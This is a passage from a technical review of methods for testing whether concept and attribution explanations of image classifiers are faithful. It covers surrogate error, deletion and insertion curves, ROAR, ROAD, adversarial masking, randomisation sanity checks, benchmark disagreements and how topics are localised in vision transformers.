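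One likely cause is label smoothing, which was used to train the final classifier but is not mentioned in the earlier description. Label smoothing trains a model to give all the wrong classes the same small probability, so their order is close to arbitrary and a short explanation is unlikely to reproduce it. Vielhaben and colleagues had likewise found that five MCD topics covered much less of a ResNet50 network trained with a newer procedure. Other differences between the two versions may also have contributed, but the change from 0.079 to 0.426 is large enough to justify measuring MCD's error on each model it is used to explain.

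The choice of test images also affects the measured error. In the same earlier version, Kumar and Ahuja slightly altered 100 images to change the model's probabilities as much as possible. An explanation would be especially valuable for such images because it could reveal that something was wrong. The logit error rose for all five methods, by 0.34 to 0.73. The probability error rose significantly only for CDISCO and CRAFT, and it fell for ConceptSHAP.

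An explanation can also trivially achieve zero error under SURF by using the class's own weight vector, perhaps under the name "ambulance direction". A reader learns from it only that the model outputs "ambulance" when it detects whatever it associates with ambulances. Kumar and Ahuja accept this point and recommend always reporting SURF alongside a test of interpretability.

SURF does not check the names of topics either. If an analyst labels a topic "wheel" when it responds to dark circles, the score stays the same. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies a version of this problem where topic directions are learned from substitute labels instead of true ones. It proves that errors in the substitute labels do no harm if they are not systematically correlated with the features the model has learned. A labelling program that mistakes dark circles for wheels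 would violate this condition if the model has a feature for dark circles.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues argue that existing measures often assess the topics alone and neglect how well the explanation conveys them. In *ConSim*, they therefore replace the formula with a simulator that has to predict the model's output from the explanation as a user would receive it. Unlike SURF, this test can register misleading names, but its score also depends on the simulator's skill.

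No other group appears to have published a reply to SURF or used it independently, so the benchmark rests on one team's implementations of other people's methods. Kumar and Ahuja report in their supplement that they had to rewrite CDISCO's gradient calculation because the published code left it out, and that they repaired a third party's version of ConceptSHAP. For object classification, they used ConceptSHAP to find 100 topics, then kept only the five highest-scoring ones for each class, which discards topics that the full set may need. ConceptSHAP's poor result may partly reflect these choices.

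The most important restriction is that SURF works only at the last layer, where the model computes a weighted sum and a linear surrogate can therefore be exact. The computation from an earlier layer to the output is non-linear, so the parts of even a correct explanation might not add up to the logit. Kumar and Ahuja leave this case to future work. Because the last layer is the easiest part of a network to explain, large errors there are a bad sign for explanations of the whole network.

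Removal tests work at any layer, and researchers still use them. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models that appeared five months after SURF, inserts and deletes the topics a model has detected. It measures a topic's usefulness by how much masking the topic changes the correct class's logit.

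## Testing by removing evidence or randomising the model

A removal test removes the pixels or topics that an explanation identifies as evidence and records how the model's own output changes, without needing a surrogate. The main difficulty is that a network always requires a complete input, so the tester has to replace whatever they remove.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, the tester deletes pixels, patches or topics in order of importance, highest first, runs the model after each deletion, and plots the output against the share deleted. The score is the area under this curve. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the evidence in the same order, so a larger area is better.

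Suppose a camera system's output for "ambulance" is 1.0 on an image divided into four patches. The blue lights contribute 0.6, the bodywork 0.3, the lettering 0.1 and the road nothing. Explanation A ranks the patches in that order. Explanation B ranks the lettering first, then the road, bodywork and lights.

| Patches deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
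| Deletion, B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |

Explanation A does better on both tests. Each explanation's deletion and insertion areas add up to 1, so the insertion result follows from the deletion result, but only because the model's output is the sum of the patches' contributions. If either the lights or the lettering alone were enough for full output, inserting one of them would restore it, while deleting only one would change nothing.

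The insertion and deletion tests can rank methods differently on real networks. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues report that Grad-CAM had the highest insertion area on the image classifier ViT-Base, at 0.525, but its deletion area was 0.138, twice that of a variant of Integrated Gradients. They suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps restore the object quickly but also include a lot of irrelevant background.

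Some researchers also delete in reverse order, least important first, and measure the gap between the two deletion curves. For explanation A, the area under the reverse-order curve is 0.75, so the gap is 0.5. Random rankings should have an average gap of zero, which makes this version easy to check.

### Pixels, embeddings and weights

Deleting a pixel means overwriting it, perhaps with black, the image's average colour or a blurred copy. The choice of fill can greatly change how attribution methods rank. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ranked nine attribution methods and three meaningless maps using black, white and two kinds of random fill. The correlation between the rankings from two fills was sometimes below 0.2 when they deleted single pixels, but stayed above 0.85 when they deleted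 square patches.

The tester can instead delete a topic from the embedding, as Fel and colleagues did with CRAFT, without first finding it in the image. Setting topic k's activation zₖ to zero subtracts zₖdₖ from the embedding, where dₖ is the topic's direction. The model's remaining layers then process the result.

A tester can also edit the model's weights. If a linear layer has the weight matrix W and the topic's direction d has length 1, the edited matrix is

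W′ = W − (Wd)dᵀ

Since W′h = W(h − (d·h)d), the new layer gives the same output for each embedding h as the original layer would if its component along d were removed from h.

However, removing a direction can take away more than setting an activation to zero does. Suppose the topics are [1, 0] and [0.6, 0.8], each with an activation of 1, so the embedding is [1.6, 0.8]. Setting the first activation to zero leaves [0.6, 0.8], the second topic intact. Removing the first topic's direction with the weight edit leaves only [0, 0.8], because the second topic lies partly along that direction. A large drop in output after such an edit may therefore be partly due to losing some of a neighbouring topic.

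### Missing evidence or damaged input

The main objection to removal tests is that the altered input is off-distribution, so the model may be reacting to the damage rather than to the loss of evidence. In the four-patch example, suppose the system's training data included no black squares on roads, and its output drops to 0.1 whenever one appears. An explanation that ranks the road first, followed by lettering, bodywork and lights, would produce outputs of 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Its area is 0.2, which is better than explanation A's 0.25, although the road contributed nothing to the original output.

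Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so the original network's accuracy fell mostly because it had not been trained on damaged photographs.

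Deleting topics from an embedding can cause the same problem in the layers that follow.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring share of pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a fall in its test accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels held useful information. The procedure trains five networks for each attribution method and share of pixels because results vary between training runs.

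Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining in a small test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to delete.

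On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did even worse than a single gradient. Only two related methods clearly beat random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

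These results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they seem, because ROAR tests a different network from the one under study. Suppose the original network recognises an ambulance only by its blue lights, and a correct explanation ranks them first. When the lights are removed, a retrained network can learn to use the lettering instead. Its accuracy will barely fall, so the correct explanation will score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can delay the drop in accuracy, so they test the effect of deleting different proportions of the pixels. *GANMEX*, which uses ROAR to compare explanations of one class against another, describes the test as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset (*GANMEX*, 2020) than of what one particular model used.

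*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a network retrained on images with missing pixels can also use the positions of those pixels as cues. If an explanation outlines a bird, for example, deleting the pixels it ranks highest leaves a bird-shaped hole that the retrained network can recognise.

ROAR also favours blurred maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that smoothing one method's maps raised their ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) explained in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that this is worrying because blurring can improve the score without increasing what the map reveals about the model. Blurring a finished map uses no information about the model, so the data processing inequality rules out any such increase.

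Their proof uses images of two random binary pixels, where the label is the first pixel. The original explanation ranks one pixel or the other first, depending on the model. They replace it with a map that ranks the first pixel first for every model. The new map contains no information about the model, but it scores better on ROAR because deleting its top pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

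The same happened with real photographs. Song and colleagues compared blurred and original maps in 81 combinations of dataset, method and share of deleted pixels. Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of them, although some differences were small. Another kind of smoothing, which spreads each local maximum over its surroundings, improved it in 74.

Blurring could in principle improve the ranking by averaging out noise in single pixels. But Song and colleagues also tested deletions that involved no explanation. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, so maps score better on ROAR when the pixels they mark for deletion form solid blocks, even if the maps contain no information about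 the model.

### Noisy filling

Retraining takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to fill the deleted pixels with more natural-looking values. A generative model could supply plausible content, but the result would then depend on that model too. ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in 2022, more simply replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where deleted pixels adjoin each other, it solves for their values together. The noise makes it harder for the network to detect the shape of the deleted region. The original network can classify the filled image without retraining.

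ROAD has the opposite weakness to black squares, because a good guess at the missing pixels may restore the evidence. A patch of blue light surrounded by other blue pixels, for example, will come back blue. The bias towards blur also remains. When Song and colleagues repeated their 81 comparisons with ROAD, one kind of smoothing improved the result in 78 of them and the other in 76.

### Adversarial replacement

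*AIM*, or Adversarial Information Masking (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026), replaces evidence with misleading values. It first makes an adversarial copy of the whole input by adding small changes chosen to make the model wrong. It starts with slight random noise, then takes ten steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, keeping every change within a set limit. The limit is chosen so that the complete adversarial copy reduces accuracy to roughly chance.

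The test then copies adversarial values into only the pixels the explanation ranks highest, or only those it ranks lowest, and measures the gap between the two accuracy curves. Hsieh and colleagues compared this approach with zero filling and with a version of ROAD's filling, on images, sound and recordings of brain activity.

One check uses random maps, for which the gap should be zero. On images, the gap was 0.000 with AIM, −0.001 with zero filling and 0.022 with ROAD-style filling, so this check gives little reason to prefer AIM to zero filling there. The differences were larger for other data, such as brain recordings divided into time windows, where the gap was 0.126 with zero filling and 0.003 with AIM.

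Another check is whether explanation methods rank the same when the tester deletes the most important evidence first as when the tester deletes the least important first. AIM had the highest correlation between the two rankings in 30 of 48 settings. But on all three ImageNet models, ROAD-style filling was more consistent, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. For zero filling, the correlations were between −0.62 and −0.31, so reversing the deletion order tended to reverse the ranking of methods. This is strong evidence against relying on zero filling for such models, even though it passed the check with random maps.

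The choice of filling can decide whether an explanation seems to work at all. On sound spectrograms, plain gradient maps had an average gap of 0.657 with ROAD-style filling, the highest of any method, but only 0.003 with AIM, hardly better than random. On images, all three fillings gave the Grad-CAM family a larger gap than gradient maps. But Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so the shared bias towards solid blocks may explain some of that lead.

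Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistency does not prove a test is unbiased, and they did not test transformers, a newer type of network built on attention. Another limitation is that AIM measures how much an attacker can harm the prediction by altering a region, whereas an explanation is supposed to identify what supported the prediction. A system might ignore an empty sky, but AIM would count the sky as important if adversarial noise there resembled an aeroplane and changed the system's answer.

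### Removing one group at a time

All of these tests delete evidence cumulatively, so they measure the effect of a low-ranked patch only after every higher-ranked patch has been deleted. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, SaCo, that deletes each group of pixels separately. It sorts the pixels by importance score into equal groups, usually ten, and fills one group at a time with the image's mean colour. For every pair of groups, it adds the difference between their scores to a total if the higher-scoring group also has the larger effect on the output, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a result between −1 and 1, where a higher value means a more faithful explanation.

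In the four-patch example, suppose each explanation scores its patches 4, 3, 2 and 1, from most to least important. Explanation A ranks every pair correctly and scores 1. Explanation B ranks only one pair correctly, placing lettering above road. That pair counts 1 in its favour and the other five together count 9 against it, so it scores (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. A random map scores zero on average.

Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on three vision transformers. Random maps scored about as high as some published methods on older cumulative measures, and sometimes higher. Integrated Gradients was the best method on three of those measures and the worst on a fourth, which deletes the least important pixels first. SaCo's correlations with the older measures were only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older measures' correlations with one another averaged 0.48. A method that combines attention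 and gradients across layers had the highest SaCo score, at 0.46, compared with 0.16 for Integrated Gradients and 0.01 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

A low correlation with flawed measures doesn't show that SaCo is right. SaCo still replaces removed pixels with a constant colour, though only a tenth of the pixels in each altered image. Its scores also depend on K, the number of pixel groups. When K rose from five to 20, one method's score fell from 0.57 to 0.29, while another's rose from 0.32 to 0.36 and overtook it. Deleting groups separately also misses duplicate evidence. If an ambulance has two sets of lights and the model needs only one to recognise it, removing either set changes nothing, and SaCo will give a lower score to an explanation that ranks both highly.

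### Scrambling the model

Another way to test an explanation is to alter the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the attribution map as they went. If the map explains what the network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are removed. They also shuffled the class labels to see whether the explanations would change.

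Many saliency maps hardly changed when the model was randomised. Guided Backpropagation did notably badly, while plain gradients did well. Integrated Gradients failed in the original tests, which ignored the sign of each score, but Sundararajan and Taly later found that it passed when they kept the signs.

Adebayo and colleagues recommended discarding methods that failed the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that this test disagrees with removal tests. When they replaced the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than gradients and Integrated Gradients, but these same methods scored poorly when they randomised the model.

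They trace part of the disagreement to noise. The usual way to compare maps A and B is the structural similarity index, which multiplies a term for the average brightness of corresponding patches by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A random map therefore appears to respond perfectly to the scrambling. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass. Stassin and colleagues confirmed the problem in practice, as their random map achieved an undeservedly good rank on this test.

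The other reason is that scrambling leaves much of the model intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry values around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

Even without skip connections, strongly active features tend to remain dominant after passing through layers with random weights. Suppose two groups of features of equal size feed into a unit, and every feature in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. According to a theorem in the paper, the probability that both groups raise the unit's value and the weaker group raises it more is at most about 3%. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore usually remain prominent in the explanation.

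Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should only detect whether randomising the model affects an explanation, not rank the methods that pass. They suggest two revisions: leaving out pixels that the intact lower layers do not use, and subtracting the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both are hard to define in general, and the second must be adapted to each architecture. A failure is still useful evidence, and much stronger evidence than a pass, since noise also passes. If the output changes completely and the map does not change at all, the map cannot be describing the randomised layers.

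### How far the measures agree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 measures, 11 of which concern faithfulness. The benchmark covers photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, and includes 326,790 maps and 378,000 scores.

For each method, model and image collection, Klein and colleagues tested whether the measures' rankings varied less than random rankings would. The faithfulness measures' rankings varied less in only 44% of cases. The proportion was 100% for Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many baselines, and 0% for a method that covers parts of the image in turn. The table shows how some of the measures ranked five methods on images, where 1 is the best of 17.

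| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Average rank on 11 faithfulness measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP (an approximation to SHAP) | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 1 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 4 | 8.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 14.7 |

Integrated Gradients clearly beats Grad-CAM on deletion but clearly loses to it on ROAD. Stassin and colleagues observed that the speckled maps of gradient methods usually score best on pixel-deletion tests, while Song and colleagues found that smoothing maps improves their ROAD scores. The texture of the maps may therefore explain much of the reversal. If so, the two measures disagree partly because each favours a different texture, and neither ranking establishes which method is more faithful.

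Agreement between measures can also be misleading. LATEC's three measures of a map's simplicity agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues doubt them because all three treat pixels separately and so rate Grad-CAM's compact regions as more complex than scattered dots. LATEC also found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, although VarGrad and a close variant of SmoothGrad had been the only methods that did well in ROAR.

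A 2026 benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues shows that rankings also depend on the model. They tested 11 methods on ResNet50, ViT-Base and CLIP, using ImageNet and ten collections of medical images, and ranked the methods by their average position on six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet50, eleventh on ViT-Base and seventh on CLIP. Grad-CAM came fourth, first and second, in the same order. ViT-Base and CLIP share an architecture, so training seems to affect the rankings too.

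These averages combine different properties, so a method can score well by being stable rather than faithful. Kowsar and colleagues also included only images that the models had classified correctly, so the benchmark doesn't test which method best explains an error.

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tests only stability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared attribution maps before and after rotating, shifting, brightening, compressing or adding noise to images. They kept only pairs where the predicted class stayed the same, because an explanation ought to change when the prediction does. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.72 out of 1, Integrated Gradients 0.46, GradientSHAP (another name for Expected Gradients) 0.43 and LIME 0.33.

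Grad-CAM's lead in stability does not show that its maps are faithful, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge. Even an unfaithful map would be perfectly stable if it never changed. The scores also compare the maps pixel by pixel, apparently without first undoing the rotation or shift. An explanation that correctly follows a moving object would then score lower, while Grad-CAM's coarse grid hides small movements.

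The published figures also conflict. One table gives the share of pairs kept for each kind of change, and its highest values imply an average of at most 41% for any dataset. Another table gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet. The researchers did not train the models on the classes in the other two datasets, so an unchanged prediction there means little. The exact scores therefore deserve little weight, although the methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets.

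### When rankings conflict

Shanklin and colleagues' proof shows that conflicting rankings do not mean one of the measures is wrong. The tests measure different things. ROAR estimates what information in the dataset is not needed for prediction, SaCo compares the separate effects of regions, and insertion gives high scores to explanations that find a small set of pixels sufficient for the prediction. A developer who wants to know whether covering a hospital logo would change a diagnosis needs a test that covers the logo in that model, with several kinds of filling, and can't rely on a high average rank in a benchmark instead.

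Other conflicts come from faults in the tests, and controls can expose some of these faults. Stassin and colleagues used three controls: a random map, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. None of these describes the model, yet no faithfulness measure ranked all three low on every model and dataset. If a control beats a real explanation, the explanation's score is not evidence of faithfulness. Blurring the map, changing what fills the deleted regions and reversing the deletion order can reveal other faults. If a method's lead disappears under such changes, that lead should not decide which method to use.

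Averaging over many measures is a poor substitute for these checks. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM have similar average ranks in LATEC, 7.5 and 8.0, but only because large differences in both directions cancel out. LIME's poor result on images is better supported, since it came last or second to last on seven of the eleven faithfulness measures. But LIME had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds, so its poor result doesn't apply to all types of data.

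None of the three benchmarks includes topic explanations, which need their own controls. A useful control would be to remove random directions from the embedding, matched in size to the topics. If the logit falls as much as it does when the topics are removed, the removal test has shown that the model is sensitive to removals of that size, not that it relies on those topics.

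## Tracing topics back to places in the image

A topic explanation usually shows where a topic is by highlighting part of the image. The standard procedure takes the topic's activation in each cell of the model's feature grid, enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image, and overlays it as a heatmap. The heatmap correctly shows which cells the topic is active in. But readers are likely to assume it shows which pixels made the topic active, and those pixels can be elsewhere in the image.

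### What one cell responds to

In a convolutional network, a cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. Its size follows from the network's design. A 3 by 3 convolution widens the field by twice the current spacing between cells, measured in pixels of the original image. A 2 by 2 pooling layer widens it by one spacing and then doubles the spacing. For the image classifier VGG-16, this gives:

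| Layers, in order | Spacing between cells afterwards (pixels) | Receptive field afterwards (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutions | 1 | 5 × 5 |
| Pooling, two convolutions | 2 | 14 × 14 |
| Pooling, three convolutions | 4 | 40 × 40 |
| Pooling, three convolutions | 8 | 92 × 92 |
| Pooling, two convolutions | 16 | 164 × 164 |

At the last layer in the table, the heatmap shows each cell as a patch about 16 pixels wide, but the cell can respond to anything in a 164 by 164 pixel square, which covers more than half of a 224 by 224 image. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) gives almost the same figures for another network, with a receptive field 163 pixels wide and a spacing of 16 pixels for images 227 pixels wide.

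Much of a receptive field has little influence in practice. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) measured how much a unit's activation changed when parts of an image were covered. In the deepest layer measured, the influential region averaged about 70 pixels wide. An enlarged map from a convolutional network is therefore often roughly right, but the evidence may lie a few cells away from the brightest one.

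*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that a topic can also be much smaller than the receptive field. To address this, it computes an attribution map for the topic by running layer-wise relevance propagation backward from the topic's activation instead of from a class score.

### Evidence from other patches

The problem is worse in vision transformers, because attention lets every patch take in information from every other patch in every layer. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the embeddings of patches on one part of an object mainly describe that part. They averaged the embeddings over each part of a bird or face, then trained linear classifiers on these averages to predict attributes such as wing colour or smiling.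 Their measure, part specificity, is the average precision with the right part minus the average precision with the wrong parts.

Attributes that often go together, such as the colours of a bird's head and wings, could by themselves produce a low score, so Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test with attention between parts blocked. On faces, the part specificity of DINOv2 was 0.018 with normal attention and 0.265 with attention blocked. With normal attention, patches on the wrong part of the face predicted an attribute almost as well as patches on the right part. Across the seven models tested both ways, blocking attention multiplied the score by 4 to 15 on faces and by 1.2 to 3.7 on birds, whose attributes are more strongly correlated.

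This experiment shows that each part's patches contain information about the whole object, but not that a model uses it. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined five transformer classifiers that do use these patches and are designed to explain their decisions by reporting how much each part of the image counted. They removed a part's pixels from photographs of birds and measured how much of the evidence credited to that part remained. Between 62% and 108% remained, depending on the classifier and on what replaced the pixels. Evidence credited to the head, for example, came largely from the rest of the image.

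The measure does not account for the sign of the evidence, so evidence that reversed direction would also count as remaining. This is unlikely to be the explanation, because in the same study Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier retained 81% to 95% of the evidence when all patches could exchange information, but only 6% to 19% when it processed each part separately.

Making the five classifiers process each part separately reduced their accuracy on birds by 33 to 82 percentage points. Some of this drop reflects unfamiliar input rather than missing information. PDiscoFormer fell from 88.8% to 55.9%, but retraining its last layers on isolated parts brought it back to 85.1%. ProtoViT recovered only to 15.4% after the same retraining.

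### Tracing a topic to its causes

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied topics whose most active patches are scattered around the image and seem to have nothing in common. Their method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), treats the topic's activation as the output to explain:

1. Find the patch where topic k is most active in image I, and record the activation, zₖ(I).
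2. Pass this number backward through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer to the input. The default method is AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention.
3. Give each input patch p the score A(p | zₖ, I), which estimates how much p contributed to the activation.

The resulting map is the topic's "effective receptive field" in that image. Han and colleagues applied the method to CLIP ViT-L/14, a large transformer version of CLIP that divides images into patches 14 pixels wide. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet.

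In one image, a topic that Han and colleagues named "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background. An enlarged activation map would suggest that the topic was about floors, but CaFE highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. According to Han and colleagues, the topic is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. They named another topic "roaring face" because it looked like an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose.

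The maps alone do not fully support such interpretations. A high score for the pills suggests that they contributed to the activation, but not that the topic needs both the pills and the face. Removing each one separately would test directly whether both are needed, but Han and colleagues do not report doing this.

The insertion tests, which measured the topic's activation instead of a class score, are stronger evidence for the method in general. At every layer tested, restoring patches in CaFE's order recovered the activation much better than restoring the most active patches first. AttnLRP did better than Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and a version of SHAP. CaFE gave a modest improvement even for topics that were already active in the right place. A mostly blank image is off-distribution, but this problem applied to both orderings.

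Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 topics of each layer by hand to estimate how often activation maps mislead. They flagged a topic if the patches where it was most active did not match its CaFE map. Such topics were rare before layer 9, where all of them were active only at the class token, an extra position that belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. The share of flagged topics rose in later layers, peaking at about 14% at layer 22. Many of them were abstract, such as "knight in armour" or "three".

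The 14% figure is a rough estimate. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective, and the count is reliable only if the CaFE map is correct. Even with perfect judgements, 14 topics out of 100 would be compatible with a true share of about 8% to 22%. The first 100 topics may also be unrepresentative of the rest. Han and colleagues used Matryoshka autoencoders, which typically train the earliest topics to reconstruct embeddings without the later ones, so the earliest topics tend to be more general.

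### Topics that move with the frame

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) introduced an automatic score for a related problem. They crop an image twice, shifting the frame by one patch each way, so that most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels. They compare where the topic is active within the shared area. The score is the average distance activation would have to move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, as a fraction of the shared area's diagonal. This is averaged over the five images where the topic is strongest. A topic that responds to local content should stay in place, so its score should be low.

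In the last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, 4,881 of 32,768 topics (15%) moved more than the chosen threshold. The shares were 29% and 32% for two other versions of CLIP. Ro and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model by looking at the distribution of scores. The 15% is similar to Han and colleagues' 14%, but this may be a coincidence, since the layers, autoencoders and criteria differ.

The topics that moved were mostly active on "outlier" patches, whose embeddings are unusually large. Earlier research found that these patches tend to lie in plain background areas and carry information about the whole image instead of their own content. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the moving topics had an average activation of 172 on outlier patches and 3 on other patches. This could explain why a topic like "Despair" is most active on bare floor, although neither study tested that case.

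Ro and colleagues' score cannot detect every misplaced topic. If a topic always appears on a bird's head but responds to the colour of its wings, it will stay on the head when the frame is shifted.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found topics in DINOv2, which they call "Elsewhere" concepts, that are active everywhere except on a particular kind of object and that classifiers use to recognise that object. A patch can encode that it lies outside a rabbit, for example, only if information about the rabbit has reached it. However, an enlarged map of such a topic would highlight the background, so a reader would probably conclude that the classifier relied on the background.

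### Overlap with annotated parts

Another way to judge a topic's location is to compare it with object parts people have outlined. *FICNN* (2023), a review of methods for interpreting convolutional networks, found that most offered only example pictures as evidence. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, proposed a numerical comparison. Their protocol turns each heatmap into a mask by keeping only its brightest points, then computes the mask's intersection over union (IoU) with each annotated part. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, so it runs from 0 to 1. The part with the highest IoU becomes the heatmap's label.

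One study compared three methods on networks trained to recognise either 70 bird species or facial attributes. Yeh and colleagues' completeness-aware method used 300 topics for birds and 20 for faces. VEBI selects the internal features most relevant to each class, and ProtoPNet is a classifier with built-in prototypes of parts. Yeh and colleagues' method did poorly on birds but was competitive on faces, and VEBI did best overall.

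This result is weak evidence about which method was most faithful. Resolution affects IoU regardless of what the model uses. If a 10-by-10-pixel beak sits inside a highlighted cell of 32 by 32 pixels, the IoU is at most about 0.1, even if the topic responds only to the beak. The three methods also produced their maps differently. The topic maps showed where each topic was active, while VEBI's maps used Grad-CAM to show where the selected features influenced the prediction.

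A faithful map can also score badly because it shows something that nobody expected or outlined. In the bird experiments, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas found that the lowest-scoring maps highlighted foliage. If a classifier recognises a woodland species partly by the leaves around it, those maps are correct and useful to a developer. *FaCT* describes a collection of annotated object parts that had no outline for a ship's mast or for the white stripe on a dog's face, although both were topics in the model. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), autoencoder topics had an average IoU of 0.20 with labelled regions, and colour topics averaged 0.10. Some descriptions of low-scoring topics were still accurate for the areas where the topics were active.

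Conversely, an unfaithful map can score well. A topic may fit the outline of a bird's head perfectly while getting much of its activation from the wings, and the results for transformers suggest that this is a real risk. A program that outlines parts without access to the classifier could achieve an almost perfect IoU. Overlap therefore measures plausibility, because it is high when a map matches the way people divide up objects.

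Sometimes the overlap itself matters. Doctors want a model to detect a disease from the affected tissue, not from a chest drain that often appears with it. Aniraj and colleagues divided chest X-rays into parts and checked whether the part that most strongly predicted a finding touched the region that radiologists had outlined. For RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, it did 53% of the time, rising to 62% when they blocked attention between parts. A low score here may reveal a fault in the model, and an explanation that showed the fault accurately would also have low overlap.

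### Building the sums into the model

FaCT avoids estimating where a topic comes from by changing the model so that the contributions can be calculated exactly. It combines a sparse autoencoder with B-cos layers, whose units have no constant term. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where cos(w, x) is the cosine similarity and B is a fixed number greater than 1. For any particular input, the cosine factor is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the input values. Suppose B is 2, w is [0.8, 0.6] and x is [4, 3]. The two vectors point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the inputs contribute 3.2 and 1.8 to an output of 5. When B-cos layers follow one another, the weights multiply, and each logit is still a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights that depend on the image.

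The sparse autoencoder, which also has no constant terms, sits at a chosen layer. It computes topic activations and passes only the rebuilt embedding on to the next layer. No residual is left to explain, because the model never uses what the topics miss. Two equations therefore hold exactly:

logit = sum of the topics' contributions

topic activation, added up over the grid = sum of the pixels' contributions

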